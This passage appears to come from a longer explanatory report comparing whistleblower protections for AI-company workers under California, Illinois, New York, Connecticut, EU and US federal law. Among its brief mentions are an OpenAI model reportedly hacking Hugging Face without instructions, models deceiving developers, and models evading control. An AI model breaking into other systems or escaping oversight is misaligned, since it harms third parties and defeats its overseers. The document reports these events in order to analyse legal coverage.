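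The whistleblower sections do not mention damages, but Greenberg Traurig, which advises employers, tells them that covered employees may seek damages, and the institute agrees. This is probably right, since the statute refers to a "civil action" and preserves remedies under other state laws. California also lets workers sue over dismissals that violate public policy. But Luskin notes that the law does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and she expects more litigation as a result. The law also sets no clear deadline for suing and does not ban arbitration agreements, so a company might be able to move a dispute from court to private arbitration.

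The state's Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which doubts that this would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. Because the protections are in the Labor Code, employees may also be able to seek labour penalties under California's Private Attorneys General Act.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million covers unreported incidents, false statements, missing documents and departures from a company's own framework, but not retaliation. Only the Attorney General can seek it. A large developer that hid an incident could owe $1 million for hiding it and $10,000 for firing the employee who revealed it. The employee's own lawsuit is the more serious threat, especially if she can recover the value of lost equity.

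### Which companies does SB 53 cover?

The whistleblower sections apply only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. In January 2026 the institute counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

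That count may have been too low even then. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and affiliates include companies under common control. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in revenue, so xAI may have counted as large.

Anthropic's letter supporting the bill described it as governing systems "built by frontier AI developers like Anthropic". In December 2026, however, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. At least one model may still have exceeded that threshold, and one is enough to make a company a frontier developer. If Anthropic has trained such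 a model, its revenue also makes it a large frontier developer.

SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for its smaller models, because that duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The whistleblower sections refer to "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size, so a covered employee at a frontier developer can also report a catastrophic risk from a smaller model. But employees at a company that has never crossed the 10^26 threshold cannot use these sections, however dangerous the company's models are. As training becomes more efficient, more companies could build dangerous models without crossing the threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

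Google and Meta were not in the January count. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders can only estimate whether either company has passed the law's threshold. For the same reason, an employee may not know whether the law protects her.

### What the legislature cut

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described it in April. By July it also contained most of the safety duties. The table compares the final law's whistleblower provisions with those in the July version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed on 16 July.

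| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |
| Outside evaluators | Companies could not stop them from reporting | No protection |
| What they can report | Activities that pose a catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
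| How the harm arises | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |

Most of these changes narrowed the protections, but the lower casualty threshold widened them. The legislature also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty for safety violations from $10 million to $1 million.

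Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They argued that existing law is clear because it protects reports of illegal conduct, whereas researchers may reasonably disagree about what counts as a danger. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if the protections covered too many people, more of those people might use them unfairly against companies. He also mentioned the companies' concern about their trade secrets.

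It is not clear who asked for which change. The most important amendments to the whistleblower sections came between 2 and 5 September. Wiener told the Public Press he could not recall the details. His office declined to name the people involved, but it acknowledged talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic.

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for leaving out contractors, because they would report to the same short list of recipients as employees. Gandhi's worry about unfair use is a better reason, since each additional person who can report can also sue. But a rule based on job titles excludes honest contractors along with opportunistic ones.

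### Reports and enforcement in 2026

Nobody outside the state government knows how many employees have used the law. The Attorney General's first summary of their reports is due from 1 January 2027, and it will be anonymized and aggregated. No retaliation suit under the new sections is publicly known.

Employees seem to doubt that a report would achieve much. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch's organisation, which supports AI whistleblowers, ran the survey, and its respondents may have been unusually worried. There are also legal grounds for doubt. The institute notes that if a danger breaks no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and the Office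 of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course.

Ganz and Koch's main complaint is that the law puts too much of the burden on employees. A company must summarise its risk assessments, but it generally doesn't have to report a specific danger until harm has occurred. Before then, it is left to employees to risk their careers by speaking up. Ganz and Koch hope that the Office of Emergency Services will demand more detailed assessments from companies. The statute lets the office set up the system for submitting summaries, but it is doubtful that the office can also dictate what they contain.

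Ganz and Koch report that the California Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July, the law's first major test. Under the law, an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is not a critical safety incident, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta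 Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) asked anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward. Bonta's November lawsuit relies on other state laws.

Section 1102.5 could still have protected an OpenAI employee who answered that request, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a violation of law had occurred. Breaking into another company's computers can violate state and federal hacking laws, but it is unsettled whether a company commits a crime when its model breaks in without instructions.

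In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security. This would also help whistleblowers, because failing to monitor models would break the law, and any employee could report it without having to show that she was a covered employee or that more than 50 people were in danger.

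## How do Illinois, Connecticut, New York and the European Union differ from California?

Illinois and New York protect AI company workers more broadly than California does, mainly because they have general whistleblower statutes that also cover reports of danger. Illinois and Connecticut passed AI-specific whistleblower rules in 2026, taking much of the wording from SB 53. New York's AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no such rules. The European Union already had a whistleblower law, and its AI Act extends that law to people who report breaches of AI rules.

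The table shows what each place offers a worker who reports a danger before it has hurt anyone. For Illinois and New York, it describes the general statutes, which protect such a worker best.

| | Who | Reporting what | To whom | If the company retaliates | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | The employee can sue and recover legal fees | January 2026 |
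| Illinois | Employees and many contractors | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A government agency, supervisor, officer or director | The employee can sue for reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and a $10,000 penalty; the Attorney General can also sue | January 2025; AI-specific additions from January 2027 |
| New York | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, and then usually a public body | The employee can sue for reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and sometimes punitive damages | Already in force |
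| Connecticut | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Not specified | The Attorney General can seek court orders and up to $1,000 per violation | October 2026 |
| European Union | Employees, contractors and suppliers, plus relatives and colleagues at risk of retaliation | A breach of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office; sometimes the public | The worker can seek remedies under national law | August 2026 |

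### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The whistleblower section of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's, including the notice to covered employees and the anonymous internal channel. It also lets covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency.

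This section would be hard to enforce on its own. SB 315 creates no private right of action for violations of it. Its civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, don't apply to retaliation. An employee who wants to sue has to use the state's general Whistleblower Act instead. SB 315 preserves that act for all employees, covered or not, and adds a ban on retaliating against anyone who reports a violation of the new AI law.

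Suppose the engineer who fears that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon works in Chicago and loses her job after telling the emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* amended the state's Whistleblower Act from 2025. Under the amended act, she would need a good-faith belief that the company's activity posed a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. She would not have to be a covered employee or show that the model might hurt more than 50 people in one incident.

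The good-faith test also helps employees who make honest mistakes. In Illinois, the junior researcher who misreads a chart could still have a claim, provided he sincerely believed that the danger was substantial and specific.

The Whistleblower Act covers contractors unless they are free from the company's control, work outside its usual business or premises, and have an independent trade. A red-teamer who works under the developer's managers would probably qualify. An employee of an independent evaluator such as METR probably could not sue the developer.

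However, a developer's own employee might be protected for talking to an evaluator. The act covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. If METR had a contract with the developer, and a Chicago employee warned a METR manager about a danger, the employee could argue that the act protected the conversation as long as the manager passed the warning on to the developer. The employee could not make a similar argument under SB 53.

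The protection that SB 315 adds to the Whistleblower Act may go further, because it does not specify who must receive a disclosure. An employee could argue that it covers telling a journalist that a company hid a safety incident, although a court might decide that the legislature meant the same recipients as in the rest of the act. The new provision protects a person who discloses "any violation" in good faith, while the older provisions protect a good-faith belief that there was a violation. A company could therefore argue that an employee who was wrong about the violation has to rely on the older provisions and their limited list of recipients.

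An employee who wins can get her job back, lost pay with interest, legal fees, a $10,000 penalty and up to $10,000 in additional damages. The act provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which could include lost equity. The company has a defence if it acted solely for reasons unrelated to the report. In California, a company can win by proving it would have fired her anyway, even if the report contributed to its decision.

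The Illinois Attorney General can investigate retaliation under the Whistleblower Act, demand documents and testimony, and sue on the employee's behalf. This matters to an employee who cannot afford a long case against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

SB 315's own whistleblower section is narrower than California's in some ways. It covers risks only from models above the 10^26 threshold, while covered employees in California can also report risks from smaller models. It also counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, which makes it harder for security engineers to show that they are covered employees.

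The required notice may not help employees much. It only has to describe their rights under SB 315's own section, so a company could comply without mentioning that employees can sue under the Whistleblower Act. The company also doesn't have to send it to anyone who isn't a covered employee.

A drafting error in SB 315 could also affect confidentiality. The bill exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but employees make these reports under section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a cautious employee might not want to rely on that.

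Employees will have fewer violations to report in the first year because large developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework, or hire independent auditors, until 2028. From January 2027, employees could report an incident that the company failed to disclose within 72 hours, or a false statement about catastrophic risk.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act included whistleblower protections when it was introduced in March 2025. In that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) forbade large developers to silence or punish employees who told the company or the Attorney General about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the company had broken no law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill counted contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers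 as employees if they worked on these risks.

The New York legislature dropped the section on employees before it passed the bill. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* lists amended versions on 3 and 9 June 2025. Both houses passed the second version on 12 June, and the text published by the New York State Senate has no section on employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it further.

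Those amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to SB 53. The act had already lost its whistleblower protections nine months earlier. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly attributes their removal to an earlier amendment, while Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly says the 2026 amendments removed them. None of the ten sections in the rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, deals with employees. The act also creates no private right of action, but it leaves rights under other laws intact.

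The most important of those other laws is section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It has no casualty threshold, so it could protect an employee who reports a fault that would probably kill five people. SB 53 would protect that report only if the company were also breaking the law.

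New York's Section 740 covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies whether or not reporting problems is part of the person's job. That helps safety testers, because a company might otherwise argue that a tester who reported a danger was only doing her job. The section also protects people who refuse to take part in a dangerous activity. Its definition of "public body" includes Congress and its members, whereas it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as "a federal authority" under California's SB 53.

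An employee who wants to go to a public body must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The law waives this requirement in five situations:

- the danger is imminent and serious;
- the employee reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or hide the problem;
- the activity could endanger a child;
- the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm;
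- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

SB 53 doesn't require employees to tell a manager before reporting to the government. If a New York engineer reported a worry about next year's model through the Attorney General's confidential portal without first telling her manager, she could lose her protection. If she had already warned her managers and they had decided to release the model anyway, she could probably report it and remain protected.

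She would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury. If she won, the court could order the remedies in the table, including punitive damages if the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton". The court could also make her pay the company's legal fees if her suit had no basis in law or fact. This discourages opportunistic claims without threatening employees who bring a reasonable case and lose.

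Employees therefore lost less than it might seem when the legislature dropped the original section. That section offered them only an injunction and up to $10,000, which the Attorney General would have had to recover for them. Section 740 gives them much more. Their main loss is the original section's ban on companies preventing disclosures, which would have covered contracts such as OpenAI's old exit agreement. Section 740 forbids retaliation but doesn't directly ban such contracts. Employees also lost the right to go to the Attorney General first, and unpaid advisers lost their protection.

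When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will give employees more violations to report and another place to make reports. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The office must review companies' reports but only "may" review the public's, so an employee's report could go unread.

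### Connecticut

Connecticut enacted SB 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Most of the law deals with subjects other than whistleblowing, such as companion chatbots. Its whistleblower section took effect on 1 October.

A section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) prohibits a frontier developer from having a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish any employee for conduct protected by the state's general whistleblower statute, such as reporting a suspected violation of law to a public body. The developer also may not have one that allows managers to retaliate against a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger. Because the section is about what companies write down, if a manager fired an engineer for a warning and no policy allowed it, the company could argue that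 it had not violated the section. The Attorney General might reply that the company's approval of such a firing shows its actual policy.

Connecticut's section does not specify who must receive a report of danger. In California, a worker can report to a manager or to a covered employee with power to investigate. Connecticut's text mentions these people only when it prohibits a company from allowing them to retaliate. This suggests that the legislature was thinking of reports within the company, and it leaves unclear whether the law protects an employee who reports a danger to the state.

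Connecticut also leaves out one of California's three kinds of catastrophic risk, a model that evades its developer's control. To be protected, an employee who thinks a model might escape would have to predict what it would do next, such as carry out a cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for covered employees by 1 January 2027. They must give "reasonable" updates, whereas California requires monthly ones, and must share reports with officers and directors each quarter. Employees can use the channel only to report catastrophic danger, whereas in California they can also report that the company has violated SB 53.

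The Attorney General enforces all of this and can seek up to $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large AI company. A court order could matter more. The Attorney General can ask a court to strike down a contract or perhaps restore someone's job, and the order stays in force while the company appeals.

SB 5 does not give employees a right to sue over violations of its whistleblower section. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, wrote in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that it worked with lawmakers to limit the whistleblower rules to frontier developers, and that the law excludes private rights of action. Other sections of SB 5 explicitly exclude them, but the whistleblower section is silent. An employee could argue that the silence was deliberate, but courts are usually reluctant to infer a right to sue when a statute names a public enforcer. The general whistleblower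 statute is a safer option. It allows employees to sue, but is of little use if the danger breaks no law.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires every member country to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that these people would be protected against retaliation only from 2 August 2026, as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the act on that date, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so the protection probably started on time too. Some AI-related reports were protected earlier. Karl Koch, whose organisation supports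 AI whistleblowers, argued in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that existing product safety rules might already cover some concerns.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, so it does not cover a danger that breaks no rule. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who finds the company ignoring a serious danger can often report that as a breach. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true. The act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

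The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. Employees, contractors, suppliers, former workers and job applicants can all qualify, whatever their role. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation through their own work. If an engineer reported a breach and the company cancelled its contract with her husband's consulting firm, he could have a claim too. No American law in the table explicitly protects relatives.

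In the EU, a worker can report within the company or go directly to the authorities. The AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports, which can be written in any official EU language and include documents, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it must then explain what it has done.

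These deadlines can determine when a worker may go public. The Directive protects public disclosure if the worker has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. It also protects a worker who goes straight to the public with reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation. An engineer who thought an attack was days away could therefore call a newspaper and keep her protection under the Directive if the danger involved a breach of the AI Act, but SB 53 would not protect that call.

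Even a well-founded report may not lead to a penalty quickly. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it and the company discuss possible problems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Could a worker in San Francisco, Dublin or London use these laws?

A whistleblower's protection can depend more on where she works than on what she has found. Suppose three product designers at the same company see test results suggesting that a model will cause several deaths. None of them is a covered employee, and the company is breaking no law.

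The designer in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has little protection. SB 53 doesn't cover her job or a danger that small, and California's general statute requires a violation of law. If she worked in the company's New York office, she could rely on section 740, but a court would probably not apply New York's or Illinois's employment law to someone who works only in California. Connecticut's ban might reach a company-wide policy, since it applies to any frontier developer that does business in the state, but only Connecticut's Attorney General could enforce it.

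She could also send information to the AI Office, since the tool is open to anyone who learns of a possible breach through work. But according to AIWI, Koch's organisation, the EU's protection against retaliation is for people whose contracts are governed by EU law. SB 53 also does not list foreign regulators as recipients, so her main safeguard would be anonymity.

The designer in Dublin can use the Irish law that implements the Directive if she can connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act. The act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so it covers this model even though her colleagues in California trained it. She should probably report to the AI Office or an Irish authority first. SB 53 does not say whether it covers employees abroad, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. American regulators may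 welcome a tip from her but could do little to protect her job.

The third designer works in London, where Google DeepMind is based. Britain has left the EU, so the Directive does not protect her unless the law of an EU country governs her contract. She can still use the AI Office's tool, but if the company identified and fired her, she would normally have to sue under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996. That act protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no law has been broken. The conditions for protection are easier to meet when the report goes to the employer or an officially listed regulator than when it goes to anyone else, so she would probably be safer warning her own managers than warning the AI Office.

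## What does federal law protect now, and what would the bills in Congress add?

No federal statute specifically covers whistleblowers at AI companies. Employees have to rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes, mainly to stop companies from defrauding investors or the government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would cover many more safety warnings, but the Senate has not voted on it since its introduction in May 2025.

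| | Who can use it | What the report must be about | Who must receive it | What the employee can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses and legal fees |
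| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Employees of listed and private companies | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees |
| Federal contractor laws | Employees of companies with federal contracts | Waste or lawbreaking on a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, certain federal officials or a manager who handles misconduct | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses and legal fees |
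| S. 1792 (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors of almost any business | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses and legal fees |

### Turning a safety warning into a securities matter

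Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank protect a safety warning only if it also concerns a legal violation such as deceiving investors. Suppose the engineer who fears that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon works at a listed company. If she tells her manager that the model is dangerous, Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't apply. But if the company has told investors that it tests every model for biological risks, and she reports that it skipped the test on this one, she has a plausible claim.

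She would need a reasonable belief that the company had misled investors about something important to them. Courts often treat statements like "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. And if the company has warned in its filings that its models might help terrorists, she would find it harder to report that danger as securities fraud, because investors have already been told about it.

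Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that AI employees can use Dodd-Frank when a company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, according to The Legal 500. Those cases concerned claims about what the advisers' technology could do, and a case about exaggerated safety claims would be less familiar.

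Dodd-Frank also entitles an employee to 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects if her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who told only her manager has to use Sarbanes-Oxley, if her company is listed.

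The SEC's rule against agreements that impede whistleblower tips, which OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in 2024, also applies to private companies. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards.

### What changed when Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its staff could already send tips to the SEC, and the listing added Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for employees who report within the company. If an employee had told her manager in October that Anthropic was misleading investors about its safety tests, federal securities law would probably not have protected her unless she had also told the SEC. If she told her manager the same thing in December, the law would protect her even if she had not told the SEC.

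Because of the listing, Anthropic must now also publish regular reports, which its chief executive and finance chief must certify. If those reports describe the company's safety testing, an employee who knows the description is false can report that specific statement.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects some people whom SB 53 leaves out. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. If an agency supplied a red-teamer to Anthropic and fired her for reporting fraud there, she could have a claim against the agency.

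Google's parent company and Meta were already listed on a stock exchange, but OpenAI was not when it dismissed the three researchers in October. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore probably could not have helped them, whatever they had reported.

### Trade secrets and government contracts

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects an employee from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If her confidentiality agreement doesn't mention this immunity, her employer can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from her under the act.

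The immunity does not stop the company from firing the engineer, and it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. So she could not safely rely on it if she showed trade-secret test results to an official.

Two federal laws protect employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. One applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and the other to most other federal contractors. OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, so its employees might be able to use these protections. Neither law explicitly requires the danger to come from the government work, but a company would probably argue that it must, and nobody seems to have tested the point with an AI safety warning.

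If a company lied about safety to win a federal contract, an employee could also use the False Claims Act. The act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf (qui tam suits) and gives employees double back pay if their employer retaliates.

### What S. 1792 would protect

Under the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employee could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would only need to reasonably believe that one of these had occurred.

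In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call S. 1792 the strongest federal proposal, mainly because of the danger test. They note that courts applying the same test to federal employees have not required a catastrophe.

But courts require more than a remote possibility of harm. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police who had warned publicly about thin staffing. It told judges to consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is, and it excluded dangers that could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions. The severity of a biological attack would help the engineer's case, but its low probability would weaken it. Her case would be stronger if she could show that novices completed more steps of a dangerous procedure with the model's help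 than without it.

The definition may also leave out an employee's first warning, because a danger counts as an AI violation only if the company has failed to respond to it. If the engineer told her manager about the danger on the day she found it, and the company fired her the next morning, it could argue that there was no violation yet because it had not had time to respond. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could avoid the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

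A second warning, made after a company fails to respond to the first, fits the definition better. Two OpenAI employees, for example, reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. If they had then gone to a regulator, they could have reported both a danger and a failure to respond to it.

An AI security vulnerability is any lapse that "could potentially" let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The employee does not have to show that the theft would endanger anyone. This definition might have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him after he sent its board a memo about security, if a court agreed that directors are people "working for" the company.

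The bill would protect reports to any member of Congress and to any "regulatory or law enforcement agency", which should include California's Attorney General. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not protect what Korbak told METR.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it contains no immunity for disclosing trade secrets. Where the 2016 immunity did not apply, the company could argue that the engineer's disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected by the bill.

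### From the Labor Department to court

An employee would begin with a complaint to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court. Both sides would have a right to a jury trial.

Under the bill, the department would follow the same procedure, including the burdens of proof, as under a 2000 law for airline workers. That law lets the department order a company to take an employee back while the case continues. The department can also make an employee who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which is too little to deter many people.

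The borrowed procedure probably also gives employees only 90 days to complain to the department, which they must do before going to court. That is the airline law's deadline, and S. 1792 doesn't set its own. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but sets a deadline of 180 days. The six-year limit that The Legal 500 gives for the bill applies to the court case, not the complaint. A researcher who spent four months negotiating her exit terms before complaining could lose her claim.

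The deadline for suing is also confusing. An employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she learned the important facts, and never after ten years. Congress probably means her to have until the later of the first two dates, because the ten-year limit would have no purpose if the earlier one applied.

Double back pay may be worth less to AI researchers than it sounds, because they can often find new jobs quickly. If the engineer earned $400,000 a year and found equally well-paid work after three months, she would have lost $100,000 in pay and could recover $200,000 under the bill. If the firing also cost her $2 million in unvested shares, it is unclear whether a court would double that amount as back pay or treat it as ordinary damages, which are not doubled.

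The bill would prevent contracts from waiving these rights, and an employer could not insist on arbitration first. Because the ban on retaliation extends to "post-employment" terms, a company could not take back a former employee's shares for speaking to Congress. But S. 1792 does not protect public warnings, so it would not have resolved Daniel Kokotajlo's dilemma when he left OpenAI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity to be free to warn the public.

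### A bill that reaches beyond AI companies

Almost nothing in S. 1792 limits it to the AI industry. The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work. Its definition of AI includes any system that can learn from data and improve, and any "set of techniques" designed to approximate a cognitive task. The bill excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but only from the definition of "artificial system". The "set of techniques" clause does not use that term, so the exclusion may not apply to it.

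An AI violation includes any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the use of AI. A clinic's billing clerk could therefore use the bill after reporting that her manager had used AI software to overcharge Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. A warehouse worker might use it to complain that automated scheduling was depriving staff of overtime pay they were owed. As more businesses adopt AI, more ordinary workplace disputes would qualify.

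This gives some support to fears of excess claims, but the clerk and the warehouse worker can already sue over retaliation under other federal laws, with similar remedies. Many of the claims allowed by the broad definition would duplicate existing ones. Congress could reduce the overlap by limiting this part of the definition to laws that specifically regulate AI.

The broad definition of an employer is more useful for reports of danger. A nurse who warned that a hospital's diagnostic software was missing strokes could gain federal protection that she may now lack.

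### The bill's path through Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Legisletter's tracker, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026.

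That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment improves on it by covering them.

Senators can easily file such an amendment but struggle to get a vote on it. The Congressional Record (2026) lists about 90 amendments to the defence bill from 24 June alone, which the Senate set aside for possible later use. In November, Congress was still working on the year-end defence bill, and it was unclear whether the bill would include the whistleblower amendment.

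In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and it is not publicly clear who objected or why. The reason may have had little to do with whistleblowers. In the Senate's last week before the election campaign, members of both parties blocked several other bills the same way, including one on children's online safety, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

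There was also no broader AI bill that the proposal could be added to. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If S. 1792 does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so some Republicans would still have to support it, and President Trump could veto it.

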